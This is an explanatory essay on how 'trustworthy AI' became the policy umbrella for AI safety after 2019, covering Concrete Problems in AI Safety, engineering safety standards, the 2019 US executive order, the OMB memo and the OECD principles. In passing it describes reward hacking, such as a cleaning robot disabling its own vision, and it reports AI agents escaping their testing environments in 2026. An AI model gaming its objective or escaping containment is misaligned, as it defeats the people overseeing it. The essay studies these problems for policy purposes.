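# How "trustworthy AI" became the policy term that includes AI safety, 2019 and after

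## What AI safety and trustworthiness meant before 2019

"Trustworthy AI" is the term that governments and standards bodies use for AI systems with a listed set of desirable attributes, such as security, reliability and explainability. Safety is usually one of them. "AI safety" is a research term for work to prevent AI systems from causing serious unintended harm, including harm that results when designers give a system the wrong objective.

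In 2019 three documents made trustworthiness the general goal of AI policy: a US presidential order in February, a set of principles from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) in May, and a plan for technical standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August. The change could have hurt safety by making it one item among many, or helped it by turning a research worry into something that officials could specify and check. Which is more plausible depends partly on what "AI safety" and "trustworthiness" meant before then.

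### Accidents in machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system. Much of the public discussion up to then had been about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. The researchers thought they could explain why accidents mattered without such scenarios, and they wanted problems that were ready for experiments.

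"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot's designer may write down the wrong objective. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't account for the vase (a "negative side effect"). If it earns reward for a room free of messes, it may disable its own vision so that it finds none ("reward hacking"). The designer may also have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. For example, the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask about every object. Even with a good objective, the robot may cause harm because of how it learns. It may put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with mopping strategies, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

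A penalty for breaking vases would protect the vase, but a room holds many other things that a robot could wreck, and no designer can list them all. So Amodei and colleagues considered penalising change in general, by subtracting from the reward some distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's current state *s*ᵢ and its starting state *s*₀. This gives the robot a reason to stop everyone else from changing the room too. A better version compares the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, which removes the changes that would have happened anyway. But standing still can also do harm, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalising influence, using an information-theoretic measure called empowerment, which captures how precisely an agent's actions control its surroundings. But on that measure a button that cuts the power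 to a million houses counts for at most one bit, since the only choice is to press it or not.

These were early ideas and were presented as such. Still, the people who had framed the problem had no agreed quantity that later writers of standards could use to specify safety in this sense.

Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security and fairness, but treated accidents as a different class of problem. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a later survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, also covered monitoring and systemic effects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents this broader scope alongside the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues. Also in 2016, a US federal research plan devoted a separate strategy to the safety and security of AI systems.

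### Safety in engineering

Engineers had a settled meaning for safety long before 2019. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards for electrical and electronic equipment. Its short guide to one of them, IEC 61508, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to health, including injury caused indirectly by damage to property or the environment (IEC, 2004).

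The word "unacceptable" is important because nothing is absolutely safe. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines safety almost identically. It describes risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It advises drafters to avoid using "safety" as an adjective where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take the word as a promise that there is no risk.

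IEC's worked example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover that workers lift to clean the blade. A hazard analysis shows that, to prevent an injury, the motor must lose power once the cover rises 5 mm, and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable that function has to be, given how bad the injury could be (a bruise, or an amputated hand) and how often somebody lifts the cover. The result is a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, and IEC supposes level 2 for the blade. An inspector can measure all of this, or at least ask for the evidence behind it.

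The vase example has no equivalent of the 5 mm threshold. The ISO/IEC guide defines "safe" as protected from *recognised* hazards, but a learning system may lead to hazards that nobody recognised. The two approaches do overlap. IEC names incorrect specifications as a source of dangerous failures, and concedes that in complex electronic systems nobody can determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour. Engineering safety also covers causes that the 2016 paper leaves aside, such as random hardware faults and voltage disturbances. But it starts from a list of hazards, and the harms it considers are mainly physical. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not limit harm in this way, and much of it is about how to deal with hazards that are not on the list.

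### Trustworthiness as a bundle

In computing, "trustworthy" had meanwhile named a set of attributes for twenty years. The US National Research Council's Committee on Information Systems Trustworthiness published *Trust in Cyberspace*, a report on networked systems, mainly the telephone network and the internet, in 1999. The committee wrote that a trustworthy system does what people expect and not something else, despite disruption in its environment, mistakes by users and operators, and attacks. The attributes were correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and survivability. Safety meant that the system would not cause physical harm to people or property, which is close to the engineers' sense.

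The committee deliberately chose a new word because it wanted one that covered all the attributes together, while existing technical terms belonged to particular professions and carried an "intellectual baggage of priorities". It also warned designers against improving one attribute in ways that weaken another. For example, a system that denies all access protects confidentiality but is useless. Adding copies of a component makes a system more reliable but gives attackers more targets.

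*Trust in Cyberspace* observed that the market had responded best to attributes that buyers could easily evaluate, such as reliability, and worse to security, where the exposure is hard to quantify. If that holds for bundles of attributes in general, a hard-to-measure attribute can stay on a list for years while people work on the measurable ones. The report also criticised every existing method of assurance (establishing confidence that a system meets its requirements) for assuming that designers know what "correct" means before and during development, which it called unrealistic. The misspecified objective that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 is much the same problem, except that the machine optimises for the flawed specification.

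Safety itself got little room in 1999. The report has a full chapter on security and none on safety.

Microsoft's version left safety out. On January 15, 2002, after a year of widely publicised computer viruses, Bill Gates sent all full-time employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Gates named availability, security and privacy as the key aspects, and told staff to choose security whenever it competed with a new feature. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard instead recalls the four pillars as security, privacy, reliability and business practices. The memo does discuss harm to customers' data and business systems, but not injuries that software might cause.

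Safety returned as a part of trustworthiness when the term was applied to cyber-physical systems, which are networks of computing and physical components, such as autonomous vehicles, energy grids and medical devices. NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) came from a public working group that NIST had opened in 2014, and it sorts concerns about these systems under nine headings. One heading is trustworthiness, which covers security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience. The series that carries the framework records outside views and does not represent official NIST positions, but NIST listed the same five items on its own programme website, so it evidently accepted them.

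The working group defined safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the life, health, property or data of the people concerned, and for the physical environment. The word "catastrophic" sets a higher threshold than the engineers' definition, while the inclusion of data extends safety beyond physical harm. The group listed controllability, which includes the ability to modify a system if necessary, under a different heading, though it is plainly a safety matter for a learning system.

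The group also described how to check an attribute. An assessor breaks a property down into smaller ones until each has a design and a test, then argues that these are enough to conclude that the property holds. For road vehicles, the framework refers to the established standard ISO 26262. The method works very well for the blade but helps less with the vase, where the unsolved problem is how to state the property.

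Two of these three lists already included safety before AI policy adopted the word "trustworthy", both times alongside security, privacy and reliability. None of the three included fairness or transparency.

The ethics of AI broadened the meaning of trustworthiness, most visibly in Europe. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed the year before, define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They include robustness because AI systems can cause unintentional harm even when their makers mean well. The guidelines set seven requirements. One is technical robustness and safety, and the others cover human oversight, transparency, accountability, fairness and non-discrimination, privacy and the handling of data, and the well-being of society and the environment. The requirement for technical robustness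 and safety also covers resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility, and it includes most of the properties grouped under trustworthiness in 1999. The other six requirements come more from fundamental rights and ethics than from computer engineering.

### Who writes standards, and what NIST can do

A list of attributes has little practical effect until somebody specifies what each one requires. In technology, this is often done through technical standards. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) uses the international standards bodies' definition of a standard as a document that is established by consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use.

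ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies. Their technical committees draft documents, and any national member interested in a committee's subject has a right to a seat. The members then vote on the drafts. A guide such as the one on safety needs approval from at least 75% of the members that vote. The two organizations' joint committee on AI, SC 42, dates from 2017.

The United States relies largely on private organisations to develop standards. Companies, academics and other volunteers write "voluntary consensus standards", which are not binding by themselves. Federal agencies send experts, explain what they need, and later cite the standards in contracts and regulations. Under the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act*, agencies "shall use" standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. People call the law the 1995 act, although the president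 signed it on March 7, 1996, according to EPA's *Summary of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act*.

The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the current revision of a White House policy older than the act, gives the detailed instructions. The Office supports the preference on the grounds that agencies benefit from private expertise and avoid writing government-only standards where a suitable one exists, and that private leadership makes the American system good at innovation. Trade law also supports the preference, because it obliges agencies to consider international standards and avoid unnecessary obstacles to foreign commerce. An agency may use something else where no consensus standard exists, or where the existing one would conflict with the law, be impractical or serve the agency's purpose less well.

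Companies must follow a voluntary private standard once a regulator writes it into a rule, and *U.S. Standards System*, an online guide, puts the number of such references in federal regulations at about 6,000. Establishing that a product meets a standard is called conformity assessment. The Office of Management and Budget states no general preference between a supplier's own declaration and certification by an outside body, so a safety standard can be mandatory even when the evidence of compliance is the supplier's own declaration.

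NIST warned in its 2019 plan that a standard written too early may not reflect the technology and can impede innovation, while one written too late may fail to displace what dominant firms have already built. The accident problems posed in 2016 were open research questions, so a standard for them was more likely to come too early than one for data formats.

NIST, founded in 1901, is the national measurement institute and part of the Department of Commerce. It develops tests and metrics, publishes guidance, convenes working groups like the one on cyber-physical systems, and coordinates federal work on standards with the private sector. It is not a regulator, so it cannot license an AI system, order a company to withdraw one or fine anybody. It also has no authority over how other agencies approach standards, with a partial exception in computing, where it publishes federal information processing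 standards. In 1999 the National Research Council's committee noted that agencies had to buy products that conformed to these standards or obtain a waiver. Private developers have to follow a list of trustworthiness attributes from NIST only when a regulator, a purchasing office or a legislature adopts it.

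## The American AI Initiative order of February 2019

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* on February 11, 2019, launching the American AI Initiative, a federal strategy to keep the United States ahead in AI. Most of the order concerns research budgets, access to government data and computing power, worker training, and protecting American technology from rival countries. The word "trustworthy" occurs once, in Section 6(d), which gives NIST 180 days to plan how federal agencies will help develop technical standards "in support of reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies".

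The order does not define this phrase or list its attributes, and it mentions neither fairness nor transparency. "Safe" occurs once, in the aim to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies". "Safety" occurs three times, always in passages about opening federal data and models to outside researchers. When agencies do this, they must protect safety, security, privacy and confidentiality, and look for safety and security concerns that arise from combining data sets or models. None of these passages is about how an AI system behaves once people use it.

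The order defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", from basic research to data sets and standards. This definition does not settle which systems should be trustworthy. It suits a document about budgets, but a standards committee could do little with it. The order gave later policy a phrase about trustworthy systems and instructed NIST to act on that phrase.

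### Trust as a condition of adoption

The order refers to public trust four times. One of its five principles is that the country must foster public trust and confidence in AI, and protect civil liberties, privacy and American values, "in order to fully realize the potential of AI technologies". The implied reasoning is that the economic gains depend on adoption, and that people will not adopt a technology they distrust. Similarly, the order's objective for technical standards is that they should make AI systems harder to attack and serve the government's priorities, which include innovation and public trust in these systems.

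The order does not explain how standards for trustworthy systems would lead the public to trust them. Trust is an attitude that people can have toward a system whether or not it is trustworthy. Drivers may trust a car with faulty brakes, and patients may distrust a diagnostic program that is more accurate than their doctor.

This reasoning gives officials a motive to prevent accidents, because accidents put customers off. But the motive is strongest for accidents that the public would notice and blame on AI. If a cleaning robot disables its own vision so that it finds no messes, for example, people won't lose trust in AI until someone finds out.

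### The memo on regulation

The order set a 180-day deadline for several tasks, including NIST's plan for AI standards. The plan had to cover the government's most urgent needs for AI standards, the standards bodies that agencies should join, and the opportunities for and challenges to American leadership in the field. NIST finished it on August 9, 2019, a day before the deadline. The instructions did not require NIST to define "trustworthy", but the plan listed attributes of trustworthy AI.

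The other task, advising agencies on regulating AI outside the government, went to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB did this in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), also known as M-21-06. The order required OMB to publish a draft first, again to help ensure public trust. OMB released the draft in January 2020 and announced it in the Federal Register on January 13 with *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020). The final text is dated November 17, 2020, about 15 months after the order's deadline. It leaves out the government's own use of AI, which Executive Order 13960 covered a few weeks later.

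The memo has ten principles for agencies to consider when they decide whether and how to regulate:

1. Public trust in AI
2. Public participation
3. Scientific integrity and information quality
4. Risk assessment and management
5. Benefits and costs
6. Flexibility
7. Fairness and non-discrimination
8. Disclosure and transparency
9. Safety and security
10. Interagency coordination

The principle's ninth place is weak evidence that OMB gave it low priority, because OMB does not describe the list as a ranking, and six of the ten principles are about how agencies should conduct themselves, not what AI systems should be like. The text of the principle first tells agencies to promote AI systems that are "safe, secure, and operate as intended", and to encourage attention to safety and security from design through to operation. Nearly everything after that is about security, with very little about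 accidents. It covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, resilience, cybersecurity, and hostile or malicious use of AI. The final version added a sentence on national security.

OMB's January draft listed the risks that bear on public trust as risks to privacy, individual rights, autonomy and civil liberties. The final version, in November, added risks to public health, safety and security. It also added an example in which regulation that reduces accidents increases public trust and so supports the growth of AI industries. This example explicitly applies the order's argument about adoption to safety.

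The problem at the centre of AI safety research appears in a technical appendix to the memo. Under "Assessing Risk", OMB warns that when people delegate decisions to an AI application, its pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent" and have unintended consequences, which fairly describes a misspecified objective. OMB lists six things that such a divergence could harm, starting with privacy and civil rights and ending with safety. OMB therefore treats safety as one kind of harm that a badly specified goal may cause, whereas Amodei and colleagues considered the badly specified goal itself a safety problem.

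In the appendix, OMB advises agencies with higher-risk applications to consider whether back-up systems are necessary and available, how people can detect and repair errors, and which "capability control methods" they can use when a system fails. OMB also acknowledges that some risk comes from "not knowing what is currently unknown".

However, the memo's general test for risk is hard to apply to that kind of danger. Agencies should separate acceptable risks from those that could bring unacceptable harm, or harm whose expected costs exceed the expected benefits. They should also compare an AI application with whatever it would replace, and one that lowers the existing level of risk should presumably be legal. This works for a driver-assistance system, because accident statistics exist for human drivers. But an agency would have almost no data for estimating the probability that a system's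 goals may diverge from its designers' intentions in ways nobody has seen yet. OMB allows a description in words where numbers are impossible. It also tells agencies to avoid a "precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard", however, so the regulator would probably have to justify acting.

OMB also focused its memo on "narrow" AI, which performs specialised tasks. The draft expressly excluded "strong" or "general" AI, which it called more theoretical. This category included systems that can work across many domains at or above human level, and systems that can improve their own general cognitive abilities. The final text drops the exclusion but keeps the focus on narrow AI, so agencies were free to raise questions about more general systems but had no guidance on them.

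Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary on the final memo, found the memo's scope reasonable but raised "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on AI regulation. Agencies with regulatory powers had to send OMB plans by May 17, 2021, listing their legal authority over AI and any rules they were considering. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), a notice dated that August, states only that the department had no information to report.

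### Safety in the research plans of 2016 and 2019

If trustworthiness had simply absorbed safety in 2019, safety should have lost its separate place in research policy as well. It didn't.

In October 2016, under President Obama, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The plan set seven strategies for federally funded AI research. Strategy 4 was "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems". In June 2019, four months after Trump's order, the council published an update, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). The update kept all seven strategies, including Strategy 4 under the same number and title, and added an eighth on partnerships between the government and outside organisations.

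The 2016 version of Strategy 4 is close to the way researchers described the problem. It gives four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe:

- They work in environments with too many possible states for anyone to test.
- Systems that go on learning after deployment may behave unpredictably.
- Human goals are difficult to translate into computer instructions, so the programmed goal may differ from the intended one ("goal misspecification").
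- People respond to the same system in different ways, and this affects how it performs.

The National Science and Technology Council's strategy cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" months after it came out. It divided the work on safety and security into explainability and transparency, trust, verification and validation, defence against attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". This made trust and transparency parts of safety, whereas later policy made safety a part of trustworthiness. Yet the strategy's stated aim was to create AI systems that are "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy". The order's phrase differs by one word, and its drafters may well have taken it from the strategy.

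The single paragraph on long-term safety discusses "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself, and calls for research in four directions. Self-monitoring architectures would check that a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals. Confinement strategies would prevent a system's release while people evaluate it. Value learning would let a system infer its users' values, goals or intentions. The fourth direction is value frameworks that can be proven to resist self-modification. The 2019 plan repeats the paragraph word for word.

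Keeping value alignment in the plan is weak evidence of commitment to it, because the National Science and Technology Council reprinted the 2016 wording of all seven strategies as a matter of method, and nobody had to decide in 2019 that value alignment should stay. The council put its new material in shaded boxes above the old text and noted that some of the original details might be out of date. Still, the government had asked the public in September 2018 whether to revise or replace the strategies, and the council reported that nobody called for the removal of any of them. The administration republished a call for research on self-improving systems in June 2019, but seven months later its budget office excluded such systems from the draft memo on regulation.

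The shaded box above Strategy 4 is better evidence of what officials thought in 2019, since they wrote it then. Its title is "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems", which uses two of the order's three adjectives. The council wrote that understanding of AI security and safety had grown rapidly since 2016, and that much of what had been learned was about new problems. Attackers can make a system do the wrong thing (with inputs designed to fool it), learn the wrong thing (by corrupting its training data) or reveal the wrong thing (by extracting private information from the model). The council added that technical solutions "remain elusive".

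All three examples involve an adversary. The three research programmes that the council listed beside the text, two at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, and one at DARPA, the Pentagon's, were also meant to counter attacks on AI systems. The other entries were a Defense Department commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety" and the Transportation Department's guidance on automated vehicles, under which fourteen companies had published voluntary safety self-assessments by May 2019. The box does not mention goal misspecification. Its closest statement is that human designers' goals should define "safe AI objectives", but the problem described in 2016 was that designers may fail to state their goals correctly.

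The 2019 material shifted the emphasis from accidents towards attacks, under the heading of safety. The box also contains demands that fit the research field well. The council wanted methods to create, evaluate, deploy and contain AI safely, and it wanted those methods to scale with the capability of the systems. It also wanted new metrics and benchmarks for "assessing the safety of increasingly powerful systems", in a form that policymakers and the public could understand.

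### What "trustworthy" meant to the people who asked for it

In its plan, the National Science and Technology Council reported that public comments had called for more attention to making AI trustworthy. The plan's introduction describes this as covering "fairness, ethics, accountability, and transparency". It does not include safety in that list, and it treats "trust and explainability" and "safety and security" as separate challenges. In the box on Strategy 4, however, a trustworthy system is mainly one that resists manipulation and does exactly what its specification requires. The plan therefore uses "trustworthy" in two senses, neither of which is a general category that includes safety.

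EPIC's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020) summarises the comments of 42 respondents. EPIC, a privacy organisation, published it after a freedom of information request. It lists nine prominent themes, including data bias, ethics, better data sets, the workforce and public-private partnerships. Neither "trustworthy" nor safety is one of the nine. Nine respondents, among them Microsoft and the American College of Radiology, appear under the theme of eliminating algorithmic bias. "Trustworthy" seems to be the government's own collective name for what commenters had mostly expressed as worries about bias, ethics and accountability.

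A few respondents asked for safety. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, wanted AI safety engineering to become a productive field and systems to be able to monitor their own safety. It also suggested limits on the speed and scale of AI "for our own protection". EPIC's submission proposed an obligation to terminate any AI system that humans can no longer control. The American Medical Association asked for security and safety in general terms, and General Electric wanted AI to be as safe as the alternatives that don't use it. These requests were too scattered to count as a trend. The 2019 plan kept its safety strategy because the 2016 plan had one, not because the public pressed for it.

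The 2016 plan had also listed ten areas that AI standards should cover, including performance, security, privacy, traceability and safety. Safety standards were to evaluate risk management, hazard analysis, control systems and compliance with regulations, all of which belong to traditional safety engineering. Goal misspecification and value alignment appear in the plan's research strategy but not in this list. Federal planners in 2016 already treated the established part of safety as ready for standards and left the rest to researchers.

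The plans are limited as evidence because they bind no company, and the council stated that the 2019 plan does not define specific research agendas for agencies or recommend any regulation. A separate strategy shows that safety remained a named part of the federal research portfolio, but not how much funding safety research received.

But the arrangement lasted under President Biden. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reaffirmed all eight strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration. By then the purpose of the whole plan was to continue American leadership in developing and using "trustworthy AI systems". In July 2025, with Trump back in office, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) promised a new research plan. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown University research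 centre CSET, the Action Plan also calls for a DARPA-led programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness, because unpredictable systems are difficult to use in high-stakes national security work.

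## The OECD AI Principles of May 2019

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD adopted it three months after the American order, which called for trustworthy systems but did not list the qualities that make a system trustworthy. The Recommendation lists them in five principles for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", and it also makes five recommendations on national policy. The fourth principle covers safety, robustness and security. Fairness, transparency and accountability appear in the headings of other principles.

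### How the OECD wrote the text

The OECD began its work on AI policy in 2016. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy decided to set up a group of experts to work out principles that would encourage both trust in AI and its adoption. The group, known as AIGO, first met in Paris on September 24 and 25, 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an account by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD. It met three more times, in Paris in November, at MIT in January 2019, and at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February. The digital economy committee then wrote a draft Recommendation based on the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft in mid-March. Ministers adopted the Recommendation in Paris on May 22.

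Trump signed his order in the same month as the group's final meeting, so neither text is likely to have been modeled on the other. But the US government had three people in the group, including Jim Kurose, the assistant director for AI at the White House science office.

The OECD lists 55 members of the group, which was chaired by Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister. Thirty-three members represented countries or the European Commission. Business had four seats, trade unions and civil society had two each, and the engineering association IEEE had one. The remaining 13 were invited experts, mostly from universities, research institutes and companies. Two of them came from laboratories that did AI safety research, but neither was a safety researcher. Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director, and Verity Harding co-led DeepMind's ethics unit. The chair of SC 42, the international standards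 committee on AI, contributed to the subgroups.

The OECD published the group's paper, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, in November 2019, six months after ministers adopted the Recommendation. The paper explains what the group meant by an AI system and divides its life cycle into stages. Both ideas went into the Recommendation as definitions.

### Why the OECD chose "trustworthy"

The committee had asked for principles that would increase trust and adoption, and the Recommendation's preamble justifies the word "trustworthy" in the same terms. It calls the trustworthiness of AI systems "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI". It also expresses the hope of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", so that companies would compete on it as carmakers compete on crash-test ratings. This can work only for attributes that buyers can compare, as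 *Trust in Cyberspace* noted in 1999.

The American order relied on the same argument about adoption. However, the OECD mentioned trust and trustworthiness separately. Its transparency principle offers one way to connect them, since people who receive information about a system can judge whether it deserves their trust.

The European Commission's expert group had already used the word in its guidelines for "trustworthy AI," published the month before, and two Commission officials were members of AIGO.

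The OECD used "trustworthy" loosely even on the day of adoption. Its press release announced standards for AI systems that are "robust, safe, fair and trustworthy" (OECD, 2019), which lists trustworthiness beside safety instead of using it as the general term that includes safety. The OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, said that governments had to ensure people could trust "that their safety and privacy will be paramount" (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019), but the text of the Principles does not give safety or privacy priority over anything else.

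Groups that had taken part emphasised their own priorities. EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) highlighted the rule of law, human rights, fairness, accountability and transparency. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB, 2019) stressed that the principles were "not prescriptive", and its list of the main themes has "robust security" where the OECD wrote robustness, security and safety. Neither list mentions safety, which suggests that neither group had pushed for it.

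The US government supported the text. Fiona Alexander, a Commerce Department official who had served on AIGO, called it an agreement "for building trustworthy artificial intelligence" (*U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, 2019). Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, said he was pleased that the text addressed so many of the issues in the American AI Initiative, according to MIT Technology Review's *America and its economic allies announce a democratic vision for AI*.

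On June 9, the trade and digital economy ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the OECD's principles, as Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported. Later that month, the G20's leaders met in Osaka and welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" based on the OECD's. The G20 includes China, which is not an OECD member. In May, MIT Technology Review had contrasted the OECD's principles with China's use of face recognition and its surveillance of ethnic groups. China's welcome of the G20 version a few weeks later suggests that the principles leave governments a lot of room.

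### The five principles and their legal force

Most of the principles address "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals who play an active part in an AI system's life, including those who deploy or operate it. In the 2019 version the five are:

1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** People should pursue uses of AI that benefit humanity and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
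2. **Human-centred values and fairness.** AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, which include privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. They should have safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination".
3. **Transparency and explainability.** AI actors should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, help those affected to understand the outcome, and enable those whom it harms to challenge it.
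4. **Robustness, security and safety.** AI systems should work properly and not be unreasonably dangerous.
5. **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for following the other principles.

Unlike the other principles, which cover how people should behave, the fourth sets a requirement for AI systems themselves. Safety is therefore the attribute on the OECD's list that most resembles a product requirement, and an inspector could in theory test a system against it.

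The OECD calls the principles complementary and wants readers to consider them as a whole. It does not rank them or explain what to do when they conflict. For example, detailed records of a system's data and decisions help people investigate accidents but may contain private information.

The OECD's Council adopted the principles as a Recommendation, which is not legally binding, rather than a Decision, which binds every member country that does not abstain. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that adhering countries are expected to do their best to implement. The text also calls on companies to follow the principles, but companies are not parties to it. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a legal commentary, notes that the Recommendation has no explicit rules on compliance or oversight, and that a company's obligations depend on how its own government implements the principles.

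### Principle 1.4, clause by clause

Under principle 1.4, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle. They should "function appropriately" and not pose an "unreasonable safety risk" in conditions of "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions".

The lifecycle runs from design, data collection and model building through verification and validation to deployment, operation and monitoring. A company therefore can't satisfy the principle with a single test before release, which matters for systems that change after people start using them. The principle also covers systems that cause damage during testing. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé recall in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), a guest post on the OECD's AI website, that AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing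 environments in 2026. Still, the conditions the principle lists are mainly conditions of use, so its drafters were probably thinking of finished products.

"Foreseeable use or misuse" covers what people will predictably do with a system, even against instructions. If drivers can be expected to read their email while a driver-assistance system steers, its maker can't rely only on a warning in the manual. The OECD does not define "other adverse conditions". The phrase most naturally covers things like bad weather, broken sensors, attacks, and inputs unlike the training data. Since "foreseeable" applies only to use and misuse, a government could also read "other adverse conditions" to include conditions that nobody predicted. The principle would then go further than the ISO/IEC guide, which defines "safe" as protected from recognised hazards.

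"Function appropriately" is broader than "function as specified". A system that follows a bad specification exactly may behave inappropriately. But the OECD doesn't explain who decides what is appropriate, so a company could claim that its system functions appropriately because it does what the company built it to do.

The test of "unreasonable safety risk" allows some risk to remain, as the engineers' term "unacceptable risk" does. It leaves governments to decide how much harm is too much, what to compare the system with, how to count its benefits, and whether the developer or the regulator bears the burden of proof. Suppose a program for detecting skin cancer misses 4% of tumours and the average doctor misses 6%. Under the principle, one government could approve the program because it is better than the average doctor, and another could reject it because a doctor working with the program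 would miss only 2%.

Governments found the test easiest to apply to familiar machines. In a report on how countries had implemented the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) gave examples of laws that prevent unreasonable safety risks, all of them on self-driving cars, in Austria, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom. Road regulators have long experience of physical injuries and plenty of accident statistics. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé point out that for many newer risks there is little historical evidence, capabilities change quickly, and a system's behaviour in controlled evaluations does not always predict its behaviour after deployment. A regulator who cannot estimate the probability or severity of a harm will struggle to show that the risk is unreasonable. Régis and her co-authors suggest that, instead of relying only on predictions, policymakers should reduce society's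 vulnerabilities and limit how far harm can spread, neither of which Principle 1.4 requires.

The 2019 version had two further paragraphs. In one, the OECD asked AI actors to ensure "traceability", meaning that they should keep track of data sets, processes and decisions so that people can analyse a system's outcomes and answer inquiries. This mostly helps after something has gone wrong. In the other, the OECD asked them to manage risks systematically and continuously at every phase of the lifecycle, and gave "privacy, digital security, safety and bias" as examples. Safety was therefore only one of four kinds of risk listed in the safety principle, and the OECD did not define it.

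### A recommendation system that meets its goal

The clause is hardest to apply when a system works as its makers intended. Suppose a video platform sets its recommendation system to maximise watch time. The system learns that some teenagers with eating disorders watch longest when it shows them videos about extreme dieting. Watch time rises, nobody has attacked the system, and no part of it has failed.

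Principle 1.4 covers much of this case. The OECD's definition of an AI system lists recommendations among its outputs, and the harm occurs in normal use, so nobody has to prove misuse or a technical fault. Worsening an illness damages health, a harm that even the IEC's definition of safety covers. The duty of traceability would help an investigator find out what the system recommended to whom. The duty to manage risk would give the platform a reason to look for such effects before a newspaper reported them.

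But the platform could argue that the system functions appropriately, because watch time was the goal. It could also argue that the risk is reasonable, because only a small share of viewers come to harm and many others enjoy the recommendations. The platform would probably hold most of the data needed to settle the second argument.

The principle also does not mention that the problem arose because the platform chose watch time as a stand-in for what viewers want or need. No clause calls for checking whether a system's objective matches the interests of the people it affects. The 2019 definition of an AI system referred to "a given set of human-defined objectives", as if choosing those objectives were outside the OECD's subject. The US budget office's later memo was more explicit about this problem.

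If the harm were milder, principle 1.4 might not apply. A system that leads people to waste their evenings, or gradually makes their political views more extreme, doesn't obviously pose a safety risk. The case would fall under well-being in the first principle or autonomy in the second, which are broad enough to include it but give an inspector even less to test. The right to challenge an outcome under the third principle would help only people who had noticed the system's effect on them.

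So the wording covers many results of a misspecified objective but not the misspecification itself. This helps officials, who can act on a harmful result without having to explain what caused it, but it gives developers little guidance on preventing the harm.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. On November 8, 2023, it changed the definition of an AI system. The new definition drops "human-defined", refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", and allows for differences in how much systems adapt after deployment. It therefore covers a system that has learned a goal from its training data that no one wrote down. The OECD reports that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the updated definition.

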